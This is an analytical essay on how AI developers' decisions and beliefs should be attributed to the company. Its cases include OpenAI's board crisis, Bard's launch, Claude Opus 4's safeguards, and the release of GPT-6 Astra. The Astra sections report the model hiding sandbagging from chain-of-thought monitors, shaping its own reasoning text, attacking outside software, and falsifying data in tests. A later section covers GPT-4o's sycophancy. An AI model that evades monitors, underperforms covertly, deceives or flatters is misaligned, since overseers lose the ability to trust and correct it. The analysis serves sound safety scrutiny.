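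Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had made the same accusation in a memo to other directors. One section was about Altman "lying to Mira" about what Jason Kwon, an OpenAI lawyer and executive, thought of the matter. But the memo does not independently confirm Murati's account. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, taken in October 2025, Sutskever said that the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that he had never asked Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board or whether Altman had wanted it to, though he said he had thought he knew at the time.

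Altman took the stand on 12 May 2026 and rebutted testimony that had disparaged his leadership (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). It is also uncertain whether anyone bypassed the board. AI Directory, a website, reported in its summary of Murati's testimony that Kwon's account differed from Altman's and that Murati sent the model for review anyway. The website is a weak source for a question that Sutskever could not settle under oath. If the summary is right, though, the episode was at most an attempt to avoid a review.

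If Altman did say what Murati remembers, and it was false, whether OpenAI had exempted the model would depend on who could grant an exemption. If only the lawyers could, a false report of their opinion would not exempt it. If the chief executive could, he did not need the lawyers' approval, though he might have cited it to persuade a doubtful colleague. Either way, it would be wrong to report that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the model. The false statement would be Altman's own act, and it would become part of a company decision only if someone relied on it to skip the review.

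OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group now settles such questions, but arguments about which releases the rules cover have continued. In April 2025, the newsletter Obsolete reported, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Earlier that year, OpenAI had released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, weeks before publishing a safety report that called it a frontier model.

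### Bard and the overruled evaluation

Google rushed to launch its chatbot Bard in 2023 to catch up with ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported that employees had called Bard a "pathological liar" in internal messages that February. A month later, reviewers on the team of Jen Gennai, Google's AI governance lead, concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. According to Bloomberg, Gennai overruled them. She replied that the decision had not been hers alone and that senior leaders from other groups had made it (InsideHook, *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a “Pathological Liar”*).

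If Gennai is right, the launch was Google's decision, and a report that "a manager overruled the safety reviewers" would blame one person for what several leaders decided. Gennai does not specify in her reply what information those leaders had. They may have read the reviewers' evaluation and disagreed with it, or they may have received only her own assessment. In the second case, they had the formal authority to launch Bard, but she had much of the actual authority because she controlled what they knew about its risks.

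Probably no one broke a rule. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews at Google were almost entirely voluntary outside sensitive areas such as biometrics, according to Futurism's *AI ethics has taken a back seat*. A product team that may skip a review can presumably also disregard its result. 9to5Google repeated Bloomberg's finding that ethics staff had been told not to "get in the way" of generative AI tools. Those instructions would have reduced the reviewers' influence but not their formal authority, because they had never had the right to stop a product.

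The evaluation was therefore a recommendation. It would be accurate to say that Google's reviewers thought Bard was not ready and that its leaders launched it, but false to say that "Google concluded that Bard was not ready".

Google DeepMind's rules are now firmer for the most dangerous models, since a governance body must approve their safety cases. This would probably not have stopped Bard's release, because Bard's best-known fault was making things up. Google's practice still drew complaints after its rules became more formal. In April 2025, Obsolete noted that the company had not yet published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite voluntary commitments to do so.

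### Five days in November 2023

Sam Altman's removal raised the more basic question of whether OpenAI's board could still make decisions for the company. Sutskever testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but thought it impossible until most directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The board then dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

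Fortune (2025) linked Altman's dismissal to concerns about his communication with the board, particularly on AI safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors, gave broader grounds at the trial, testifying that the cause was a pattern of behaviour involving honesty and candour rather than any one act (Lopatto 2026, reporting for The Verge). She had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and was used to the board not being well informed. The dismissal therefore shows that the board did not trust its chief executive, but not that OpenAI considered any of its models unsafe.

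| Date | Events | OpenAI's official position | Who could make it effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 November | The board votes to remove Altman, announces it and makes Murati interim chief executive | Altman should not lead the company | The board, or so it seemed |
| 18–19 November | Executives press for his return, and the board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider | Unchanged | Unclear |
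| 20 November | Most employees threaten to leave for Microsoft | Unchanged | Nobody, without the staff |
| 21–22 November | The board agrees to bring Altman back, and most of its members leave | Altman should lead the company | A new board, with the staff's support |

Only OpenAI's board had the right to appoint or remove a chief executive, so until the board changed its mind, OpenAI's position was that Altman should not lead it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter threatening to leave, according to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Tech). On the summative account of group belief, that is easily enough to say that OpenAI wanted Altman back. But the choice was the board's, so the letter was a demand to the board and not a decision by OpenAI.

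Actual authority shifted much faster than formal authority. Murati, whom the board had just put in charge, began working to bring Altman back. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* reports that she privately supported the board's original decision while she was in touch with Altman about his return. Toner later said, in the account on Phoenix Tech, that Murati had been watching to see which side would win without realising that she was the one who would decide it. Sutskever had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but they had badly misjudged whether anyone would work for his replacement.

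The board members also disagreed among themselves. Sutskever testified that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that this could be consistent with its mission, which Sutskever thought was clearly wrong. That weekend, the directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a proposal to merge the companies and have Anthropic take over the leadership. By Sutskever's account, he was very unhappy about the proposal and the other directors were much more supportive, but the talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. It would have been inaccurate to report that "OpenAI wanted to merge with Anthropic", because a brief discussion among a few directors did not establish the company's position.

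Altman's return did not break the rules, because the board itself agreed to resign and restore him. The decision was still OpenAI's even though its employees had pressed for it, just as a product recall made under threat of a boycott is the company's decision and not its customers'. If the staff had instead started taking orders from Altman while his dismissal stood, he would have been running OpenAI without being its chief executive. Both the dismissal on 17 November and the reinstatement five days later were OpenAI's decisions, and the second did not retroactively cancel the first.

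According to Lopatto, Altman told the court that the directors refused to give their reasons when they dismissed him. Sutskever conceded that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Both are reasons to criticise the decision, but it was still the board's decision.

New directors then hired a law firm to investigate the dismissal. In 2024, OpenAI created the board's Safety and Security Committee. Altman was originally a member but no longer was by September. In an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI committed to giving the committee an effective approval right by contract. That strengthens the committee's formal authority, but it would still need staff to carry out its decisions if they revolted again.

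### Whether a safety function can outlast its team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI disputes this but, as The Next Web pointed out, doesn't dispute that senior staff in existing teams now share the work. The disagreement is about whether these people still form a team. They probably don't if a team needs one head and one remit, because the former head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to work on self-improving AI after about five months in the job. OpenAI can say it still has a team if that just means the people who do the work and report to the same senior manager.

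The reorganisation was OpenAI's act under either description, since nobody has suggested that a manager did it without permission. It is harder to tell whether the function survives, because OpenAI may no longer have a team with an overall view of the risks.

The Next Web argued that a named team had previously "owned" the judgement that a model had reached a critical threshold, but OpenAI's written rules give the review to the Safety Advisory Group and the final decision to leadership. On paper, the function could therefore continue without the team. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson had already told Obsolete that several teams shared preparedness work and that the company had consolidated all governance under the advisory group. By then, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had been head of Preparedness, had left the role for a job on healthcare applications.

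OpenAI's later decisions are some evidence that the function survived. After the reported break-up, the company classed Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, and in September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so staff were still finding risks and people with authority were still acting on them. However, much of the work on Astra may have begun before July, and staff can keep using a former team's methods for a while even if nobody maintains them. A harder test would be a risk that involves both biology and cybersecurity, or a disagreement between the people responsible for each.

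A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures at OpenAI were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised". A company could lose a safety function this way without anyone deciding to end it, if each person did part of the work and nobody checked the whole against the company's commitments. It could also lose one if staff became afraid to report bad news. In October 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported the dismissed researchers' claim that firing them would have this effect, which OpenAI disputed. If the researchers are right, that fear would do more damage than a change in reporting lines.

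### Whether a decision outside the rules is the company's

French's theory seems to imply that a decision made outside a company's rules is not the company's decision. But if this held for every rule, no developer could ever break its own safety framework, because any release that violated the framework would count as the act of disobedient employees.

French's argument works for rules that give people the power to act for the company, such as a rule that the chief executive decides on releases, but not for rules that limit how they may use that power, such as a rule that they must get a review first. A person who has the power but breaks a limit on it still acts for the company and puts it in breach of its own rules, whereas a person who never had the power acts alone, unless someone with authority ratifies the act.

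The requirement for the joint board's approval only limited the power to run tests, so the test in India was still Microsoft's, though improperly done. By contrast, an engineer who secretly put a developer's model online for anyone to download would have no power to release it. It would be false to say that the company released its model, though the company might be to blame for poor security.

A rule that two officers must approve a release is harder to classify, because it could either define who has the power to release a model or limit a power that the chief executive already has. In the imagined case at Anthropic, the company's next actions would be better evidence than the rule's wording. If the board withdrew the model as soon as it learned of the release, it would be treating the release as unauthorised. If the board knew and left the model on sale for months, it would in effect have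 ratified the release. But that would not mean that the Responsible Scaling Officer had found the risks acceptable, or that the company had ever made the determination its policy requires.

### When a rule stops being the company's rule

People also say that a rule a company regularly bypasses is no longer its rule. This is partly right, because a developer's last ten releases are a better guide to its next one than its handbook is. If the head of product has approved every major release for two years and everyone accepts this, a handbook that gives the decision to the chief executive no longer describes how the company decides.

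But a rule can stay in force even when people often break it, as speed limits do. How people react to a breach, which is Hart's test, is a better guide to whether a rule still holds. When Microsoft admitted that the board had not reviewed the India tests, its spokesman added that approval had come later, which would have been pointless if nobody thought approval was necessary. Similarly, if Altman did tell Murati that lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip the board, he was offering an excuse, which he would have needed only if he still recognised the rule.

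The evidence also falls well short of showing that companies regularly bypass required reviews. It consists of one confirmed breach, in India, and one disputed episode that may have ended in a review. Microsoft reported that several models had gone through the review process. Google's ethics reviews are not an example either, because Google never required them.

A rule lapses when the people who could enforce it know about breaches but stop objecting, and everyone else starts to plan on the assumption that they won't object. Kokotajlo's claim that the board did nothing about Bing after learning of the test would, if true, be a step towards such a lapse. One failure to act could be an oversight, but after five or six, a product manager could reasonably conclude that the review was optional.

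A company can also keep a rule but make it ineffective. In 2024, the Sun Journal carried a report that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol for GPT-4 Omni to meet a May launch date that the company's leaders had already set. Before testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to celebrate the model. The team did run the tests, so it would be false to say that OpenAI skipped them. But if tests can't change the launch date, they give evaluators very little authority, even if the rules require them. Kokotajlo complained more broadly that OpenAI's safety protocols rarely seemed to slow anything down. That could mean that the models were safe enough or that the reviews didn't matter.

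A published safety framework is a promise to outsiders as well as a set of instructions to staff. If staff all come to understand that a required review has become optional, the instruction lapses, but the promise still holds because the people who rely on it were not part of that understanding and may not know about it. The developer therefore still owes the public either the review or a revised framework.

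## Whether releasing a model shows that the company believes it is safe

When a developer releases a model under its own rules, the release is the company's decision. People often infer a belief from it too, on the grounds that a company wouldn't release a model it thought unsafe. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The company released the model.
2. The people who made the decision judged the model's risk acceptable.
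3. Anyone who judges a model's risk acceptable believes that the model is safe.
4. Whatever those people believe, the company believes.

If all four are true, the company believes its model is safe. It is usually easy to check whether a company released a model, but the company may have released only part of it, or only to some people. The Stack reported that OpenAI at first gave GPT-6 Astra only to selected customers and let only a small group of testers use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. An executive could think Astra is safe only with those restrictions.

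Decision-makers who never considered a risk cannot have judged it acceptable. Whether their beliefs are also the company's depends on which account of group belief is right. The weakest premise is that judging a risk acceptable means believing the model is safe. People can act on a claim without believing it and tolerate a risk without thinking it is small.

A release is still some evidence that the company believes the model is safe, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the company releases models it believes are unsafe. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company believes its new model is safe, and knows that the company releases every model it believes is safe. If the company also releases 90 percent of the models it believes are unsafe, a release raises the outsider's probability only to about 53 percent. If it releases just 10 percent of them,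 the probability rises to about 91 percent. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra therefore makes its other releases a little more informative.

### Acting on a claim without believing it

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished believing a claim, which he described as being disposed to feel that it is true, from accepting it as a basis for action. People can decide to accept a claim, and may have practical reasons to, but they usually can't decide to believe it. A lawyer can accept a client's innocence throughout a trial while privately doubting it.

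The American philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out in the same year that acceptance can also vary with the stakes. In his example, someone thinks his chair and his ladder are equally likely to be sound. He takes the chair for granted but checks the ladder before climbing it, because a fall from the ladder would be much worse. He therefore accepts that the chair is sound, but not that the ladder is.

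An executive who is 90 percent sure that a model's safeguards will hold might similarly assume they will when she sets a launch date, but not when she decides whether to keep an emergency team on call. The launch date shows only that she accepted the claim for one purpose. Accepting a risk is different from accepting the claim, since she could be willing to run a 3 percent risk of serious failure without treating the model as safe for any purpose.

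A company might release a model because it believes the model is safe, or because it thinks the model is risky but expects a rival to release a similar one anyway. An interpretivist, who reads belief from conduct, can use the rest of the company's conduct to help tell these apart. With Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of the model with tools, at what it called "significant compute cost". It had estimated that similar monitoring inside the company required roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models used. A company that was certain its model would behave would have little reason to devote so much computing power to monitoring it. The release and the monitoring together fit a more cautious belief, that misbehaviour is possible but the risk is tolerable.

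### Disagreeing about the odds or about what to tolerate

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows established standards in separating risk analysis from risk evaluation. In risk analysis, people estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In risk evaluation, they decide whether the risk is acceptable. A reviewer and an executive can disagree at either stage, and outsiders may not be able to tell which stage it was.

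In both cases below, each person favours release only if the estimated chance of serious failure is no higher than they would tolerate.

| Case | Reviewer | Executive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tolerances | Estimates 3%, tolerates 1% | Estimates 3%, tolerates 5% | The reviewer advises against release and the executive releases |
| Different estimates | Estimates 3%, tolerates 1% | Estimates 0.5%, tolerates 1% | The reviewer advises against release and the executive releases |

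Only the people with different estimates disagree about how safe the model is. The reviewer thinks serious failure is six times as likely as the executive does, so at least one of them is wrong about the model, and more tests might show who. They would agree to hold the model back if the tests convinced both that the chance of serious failure was 2 percent, and to release it if the tests convinced both that it was 0.8 percent.

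The people with different tolerances already agree about the model, so testing it can't settle their disagreement about releasing it. They would still disagree if they both learned that the chance of a serious failure was 2 percent. A tolerance reflects what someone thinks is at stake. Suppose a successful release brings a benefit *B* and a serious failure causes a loss *L*. If the probability of failure is *p*, releasing is better than not releasing when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, or when *p* is less than *B*/(*B* + *L*). Someone who tolerates 1 percent is therefore treating a failure as 99 times as bad as a success is good, and someone who tolerates 5 percent is treating it as 19 times as bad. The executive may be counting the company's profits as a benefit, while the reviewer gives more weight to people who would suffer from a failure without having used the model.

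One objection is that "safe" already means "safe enough". ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. By that definition, the reviewer and the executive do disagree about whether the model is safe, because they tolerate different levels of risk. But they agree about *how* safe it is, since both expect a serious failure in three such releases out of a hundred. A reporter who wrote that "the company thinks the model is safe" would hide that its executive expects the same failure rate as the reviewer.

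Two people can also agree to release a model while holding very different views of its risk. If the reviewer estimated a 3 percent risk and tolerated 5 percent, while the executive estimated 0.5 percent and tolerated 1 percent, both would favour release.

The two kinds of disagreement are also harder to separate in practice. An executive who would privately accept a 5 percent risk, but whose company has set a limit of 1 percent, has a motive to argue that the risk is lower than estimated, which will make the dispute sound like one about evidence. If a company sets no numerical limit, as with OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently" minimise a risk, outsiders often can't tell whether a critic and an executive disagree about how great the danger is or about what "sufficiently" means.

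### When a company cannot rule a danger out

A company may also have no belief about whether a model is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which included stronger protection against theft of the model and filters to block help with weapons. The company had designed these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 was such a model, but could not rule this out as it had for every earlier model. In one of its trials, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Opus 4 as with the internet alone.

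OpenAI reasoned similarly in August, when it gave GPT-5's reasoning model a High rating in biology as a precaution. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for a High rating. OpenAI had done the same with an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. Astra's High rating in biology was also precautionary.

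In each case the company had not decided whether the model had the dangerous capability, but chose safeguards as if it did. This can be sensible even when the danger is unlikely. If going without safeguards on a dangerous model would be 20 times as bad as the burden of applying them, they are worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 5 percent. A company could therefore apply them while thinking it 90 percent likely that the model did not need them.

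By releasing Opus 4, Anthropic committed itself to the claim that the remaining risk was acceptable with ASL-3 safeguards in place, whether or not the model could help people build weapons. It would be wrong to report that Anthropic believed the model had this capability, or that it had found the model harmless.

However, "cannot rule out" is vague and could describe a 5 percent chance or a 60 percent one. Using the phrase can also leave the question open indefinitely, because a company that has already applied the safeguards has less reason to pay for studies that would settle it.

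### The release of GPT-6 Astra

In less than four weeks, OpenAI went from suspending judgement about whether Astra had Critical capabilities in cybersecurity to believing that it did. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule them out. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training and tests. OpenAI did not yet believe that Astra was Critical, but it was already taking many of the precautions a Critical model would need.

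On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the hold on its largest planned run. It said that much of its work with Astra was still on hold until it could move to more secure systems, and that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns.

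The slowdown doesn't show that OpenAI thought Astra too dangerous to release. Part of the problem was the security of the systems OpenAI used to train and test its models, which it could fix without changing Astra. Fortune also reported that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level while it worked out further protections. A required pause is weaker evidence of what a company believes than a voluntary one.

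On 1 September, OpenAI said it now believed Astra was Critical. Besides breaking into a hardened operating system, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. Among other evidence, it reported that Astra had refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help), compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was relying on further safeguards to catch requests the model did not refuse. It had restarted its large training run four days before the announcement, after putting new requirements in place.

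This statement is better evidence of OpenAI's position than the release two days later, because the company made it in its own name and on the question its framework required it to answer. OpenAI said that the model's capabilities were dangerous and that the residual risk was low enough, so "OpenAI thinks Astra is safe" conveys only the judgement about residual risk.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. In the safety overview it published that day, OpenAI reported that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but that its monitorability had decreased.

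### How far monitorability fell

Models like Astra produce a chain of thought, text in which they reason before acting or answering. Monitorability is how well a monitoring system can detect a model's misbehaviour from this text, its actions or both. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reading the reasoning can work far better than watching only actions and outputs. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Its wrong answers would look like honest mistakes, but its chain of thought might reveal that they were deliberate.

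In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explained why the company had made this method its "primary bet" for checking alignment: if training rewards only the results of a model's reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in the reasoning itself. But Pachocki added that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method was "progressively diminishing".

In the system card, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how much a monitor could learn from Astra's chain of thought. Astra wrote less than Sol and often left out the evidence a monitor needed. It was also much better at following OpenAI's instructions about what to write in its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. It succeeded in 60.9 percent of chains of about a thousand tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 16.1 percent for Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag (deliberately underperform)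 on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11 percent of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

UK AISI also estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra could solve half of the mathematics problems at a difficulty of about 31 minutes, up from under four minutes for Sol. It warned that the 31-minute figure might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

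Monitors did better when they could also see Astra's actions. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a honeypot, and a monitor that saw everything caught every successful attack. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. A monitor is therefore still likely to catch openly destructive actions, but it may miss Astra quietly holding back effort.

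OpenAI wrote that Astra's alignment results "make us confident in still deploying this model". It regards alignment as the main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. This argument works only if the improvement in alignment outweighs the loss of monitorability. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, Astra drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. If serious misbehaviour really fell that much, less of it would go unnoticed, unless monitors now miss more than about twice the share they missed before.

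But a monitor produces the flags, so Astra may have fewer because the monitor catches less of its misbehaviour. If the monitor caught 80 percent of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 37 percent of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. Such a large gap is unlikely for actions that monitors can detect directly, such as deleting data or disabling a safeguard, but more plausible for sandbagging.

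The outside tests gave mixed results. In simulated cybersecurity challenges, UK AISI found that Astra misbehaved, for example by attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. However, Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it was being tested, and Apollo had only three days with the model. Apollo therefore thought the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

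In *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that some of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's alignment came from reading its chain of thought. If so, OpenAI's argument that weakened chain-of-thought monitoring was tolerable relied partly on that same monitoring. Mowshowitz accepted that this does not undermine results about what Astra did.

Even if all of OpenAI's evidence is sound, Astra could be "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and still be dangerous. OpenAI also called Astra the most aligned model available. In *GPT-6 Astra*, Mowshowitz asked why the company thought Astra was better aligned than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

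### The aim of preserving monitorability

OpenAI had said repeatedly that it wanted to keep its models monitorable. In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, on the company's alignment blog, that chain-of-thought monitorability was "an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy". On the day it released Astra, OpenAI called preserving chain-of-thought monitorability "a core goal of the research program".

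Other developers shared the aim. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, asked developers to consider how their choices in building a model affect its monitorability. The paper's co-authors included researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Pachocki was also a co-author, as The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) pointed out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, went further in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), which recommends making monitorability "a key metric in development and deployment decisions".

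Astra became harder to monitor during training, not as a result of its release. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI said it had not intended Astra to write out its reasoning less often. A company can sincerely pursue a goal and miss it, so the decline alone doesn't show that OpenAI had given up on monitorability. But OpenAI could have held the model back while it looked for a remedy, so the release shows that it did not treat the lost monitorability as a sufficient reason to wait.

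Some of the criticism was about Astra's use of recurrent depth, a technique in which a model processes the same text several times internally before writing anything. If OpenAI had chosen this design knowing that it would substantially reduce monitorability, it would be harder to believe that preserving monitorability was a core goal. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that OpenAI was "quite confident" that design changes did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, though it was still investigating what did. The outside experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique much further.

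OpenAI promised not to accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit" in future models without new ways to demonstrate alignment. It did not say what the limit is, so outsiders will not be able to tell whether a later release breaks the promise.

### What OpenAI's researchers objected to

Several OpenAI employees posted concerns about Astra's monitorability on social media. One was Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 paper, who had since joined the company. The Stack quoted Korbak's X post about being "deeply worried by the trend". Korbak wrote that OpenAI had no good substitute for monitoring the chain of thought. In other posts, collected in Mowshowitz's *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, Korbak also called Astra more aligned than earlier models and wrote that monitors that see both reasoning and actions still worked reliably.

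Marcus Williams described Astra as OpenAI's first model to evade chain-of-thought monitors in sabotage tests, and hoped the company could reverse the trend. Micah Carroll called the decrease in monitorability important and wanted developers to agree on shared limits.

In these posts, all three objected to a trend, but none wrote that OpenAI should have held Astra back, so it would be wrong to cite them as employees who opposed the release. It would also be wrong to count them as supporters, because employees may have good reasons not to criticise their company's decisions in public.

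Other colleagues disagreed about how much to rely on the method. Joshua Achiam argued that the chain of thought had always been too fragile for long-term safety and that developers should not make its legibility a principle. Yo Shavit, of the OpenAI Foundation, replied that this was no reason to break something useful before a replacement existed. An employee who posts as "roon" agreed with Achiam that the method would eventually fail, but insisted that models must stay monitorable in some way, and added that this was "not in any way the house position". Their dispute was about research strategy, so they could all accept every result in Astra's system card.

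Three days after the release, Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". This was a claim about future models, so it is consistent with believing that Astra was fit to release.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI knew about the loss of monitorability in Astra and released the model anyway. By contrast, it recognised the main fault in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o only after users had received the update. ChatGPT had become sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

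In a review published on 2 May, OpenAI said that its standard test results had looked good and that users in small trials had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The company released the new version because of the favourable response from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

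In this case the release is fairly good evidence that the people who approved the update believed it was an improvement. Almost every measurement suggested that it was, and they probably agreed. But they seem never to have asked whether it was too sycophantic, so the release does not show that they believed it wasn't. It is fair to say that OpenAI gave the metrics more weight than its expert testers' impressions, but saying that it ignored a warning about sycophancy would be an exaggeration, because the testers had reported only a vague unease. When the company called the decision wrong in May, it was judging it with hindsight, not admitting to having known better in April.

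OpenAI then committed to letting such concerns block a launch even when the metrics looked good. By August it also had a measure of sycophancy, and it scored GPT-4o at 0.145 and GPT-5's main model at 0.052 (lower is better). If the company now released a model with a high score, it could no longer say that it hadn't tested for sycophancy.

### Thiokol and the Challenger launch

Engineers at Morton Thiokol gave a much more specific warning on 27 January 1986, the evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched. Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets, which had rubber O-rings in their joints to keep hot gas from escaping. The engineers feared that cold would make the rings too stiff to seal. On a conference call, Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for the next morning was below freezing.

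NASA officials challenged this advice, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to discuss it among themselves. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson, argued again for a delay. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, then told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Without polling the engineers, four managers, including Lund, decided in favour of launching, and Thiokol sent NASA a signed recommendation to proceed. The next day a joint in one of the boosters failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

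The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position and recommended the launch at NASA's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The recommendation was still Thiokol's, because managers with the authority to speak for the company gave it. If there had been a way to record the engineers' dissent alongside it, senior NASA officials might have learned that the company was divided.

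Thiokol's engineers and managers disagreed mainly about the factual question of whether cold made the joints more likely to fail. In the new recommendation, the managers called the evidence on temperature inconclusive. It did look weak that evening, because the discussion focused on flights with damaged rings, one of which was in warm weather. The pattern was much clearer when the commission included the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found an even larger disagreement about facts at NASA, where estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

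Like Thiokol's managers, Anthropic thought the evidence of danger was inconclusive before it released Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic added safeguards because it could not rule the danger out, while Thiokol advised NASA to launch because it could not prove that launching was dangerous. Lund later testified that Thiokol had ended up trying to prove that the boosters would not work, when it normally had to show that they were ready to fly.

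In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that people at NASA and Thiokol had, over several years, come to regard some damage to the rings as normal. On her account, the managers saw another launch as an acceptable risk and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. If she is right, the recommendation may have expressed what most of the four managers believed. This is harder to accept about Lund, who had presented the advice against launching earlier that evening. No new data arrived during the break, so his change of position is better evidence of what he was willing to accept as a manager than of what he believed as an engineer.

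## Who speaks for the company, and how dissent is recorded

Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice-president in charge of the booster programme, signed the recommendation to launch Challenger, and NASA treated it as the company's. AI developers' positions reach the public in much the same way, when one person writes or says something and others take it as the company's view. Those others are sometimes wrong, because a person who can speak for a company may be speaking only for themselves.

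### How one person can speak for many

In *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014), the philosopher Kirk Ludwig analysed cases in which one person's act counts as something a group does, such as a spokesperson's announcement. Ludwig thinks the group makes the announcement because its members accept that what she says in her role, in the right circumstances, counts as theirs. They take part by giving her the role and upholding it, so the announcement is theirs even if they are asleep when she makes it. He doesn't think this requires a group mind.

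Jennifer Lackey's *Group Assertion* (2018) separates two ways in which a group can assert something. The members can coordinate their own acts, as people do when they sign a joint letter. Or a spokesperson can make the assertion for them, which requires that she:

- reasonably intends her words to convey the claim;
- has the authority to convey information on that subject;
- speaks by virtue of her authority as the group's representative.

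A developer's head of safety may have the authority to announce that a model failed a test, but not to announce the company's revenue. If she tells a friend over dinner that the model frightens her, she isn't speaking for the company.

Lackey doesn't require the members to have considered the claim beforehand. So Frank Shaw's denial that Microsoft had used an OpenAI model in India was Microsoft's assertion, even though he apparently didn't know the facts. Lackey also doesn't require anyone to believe the claim, which is why a group can lie.

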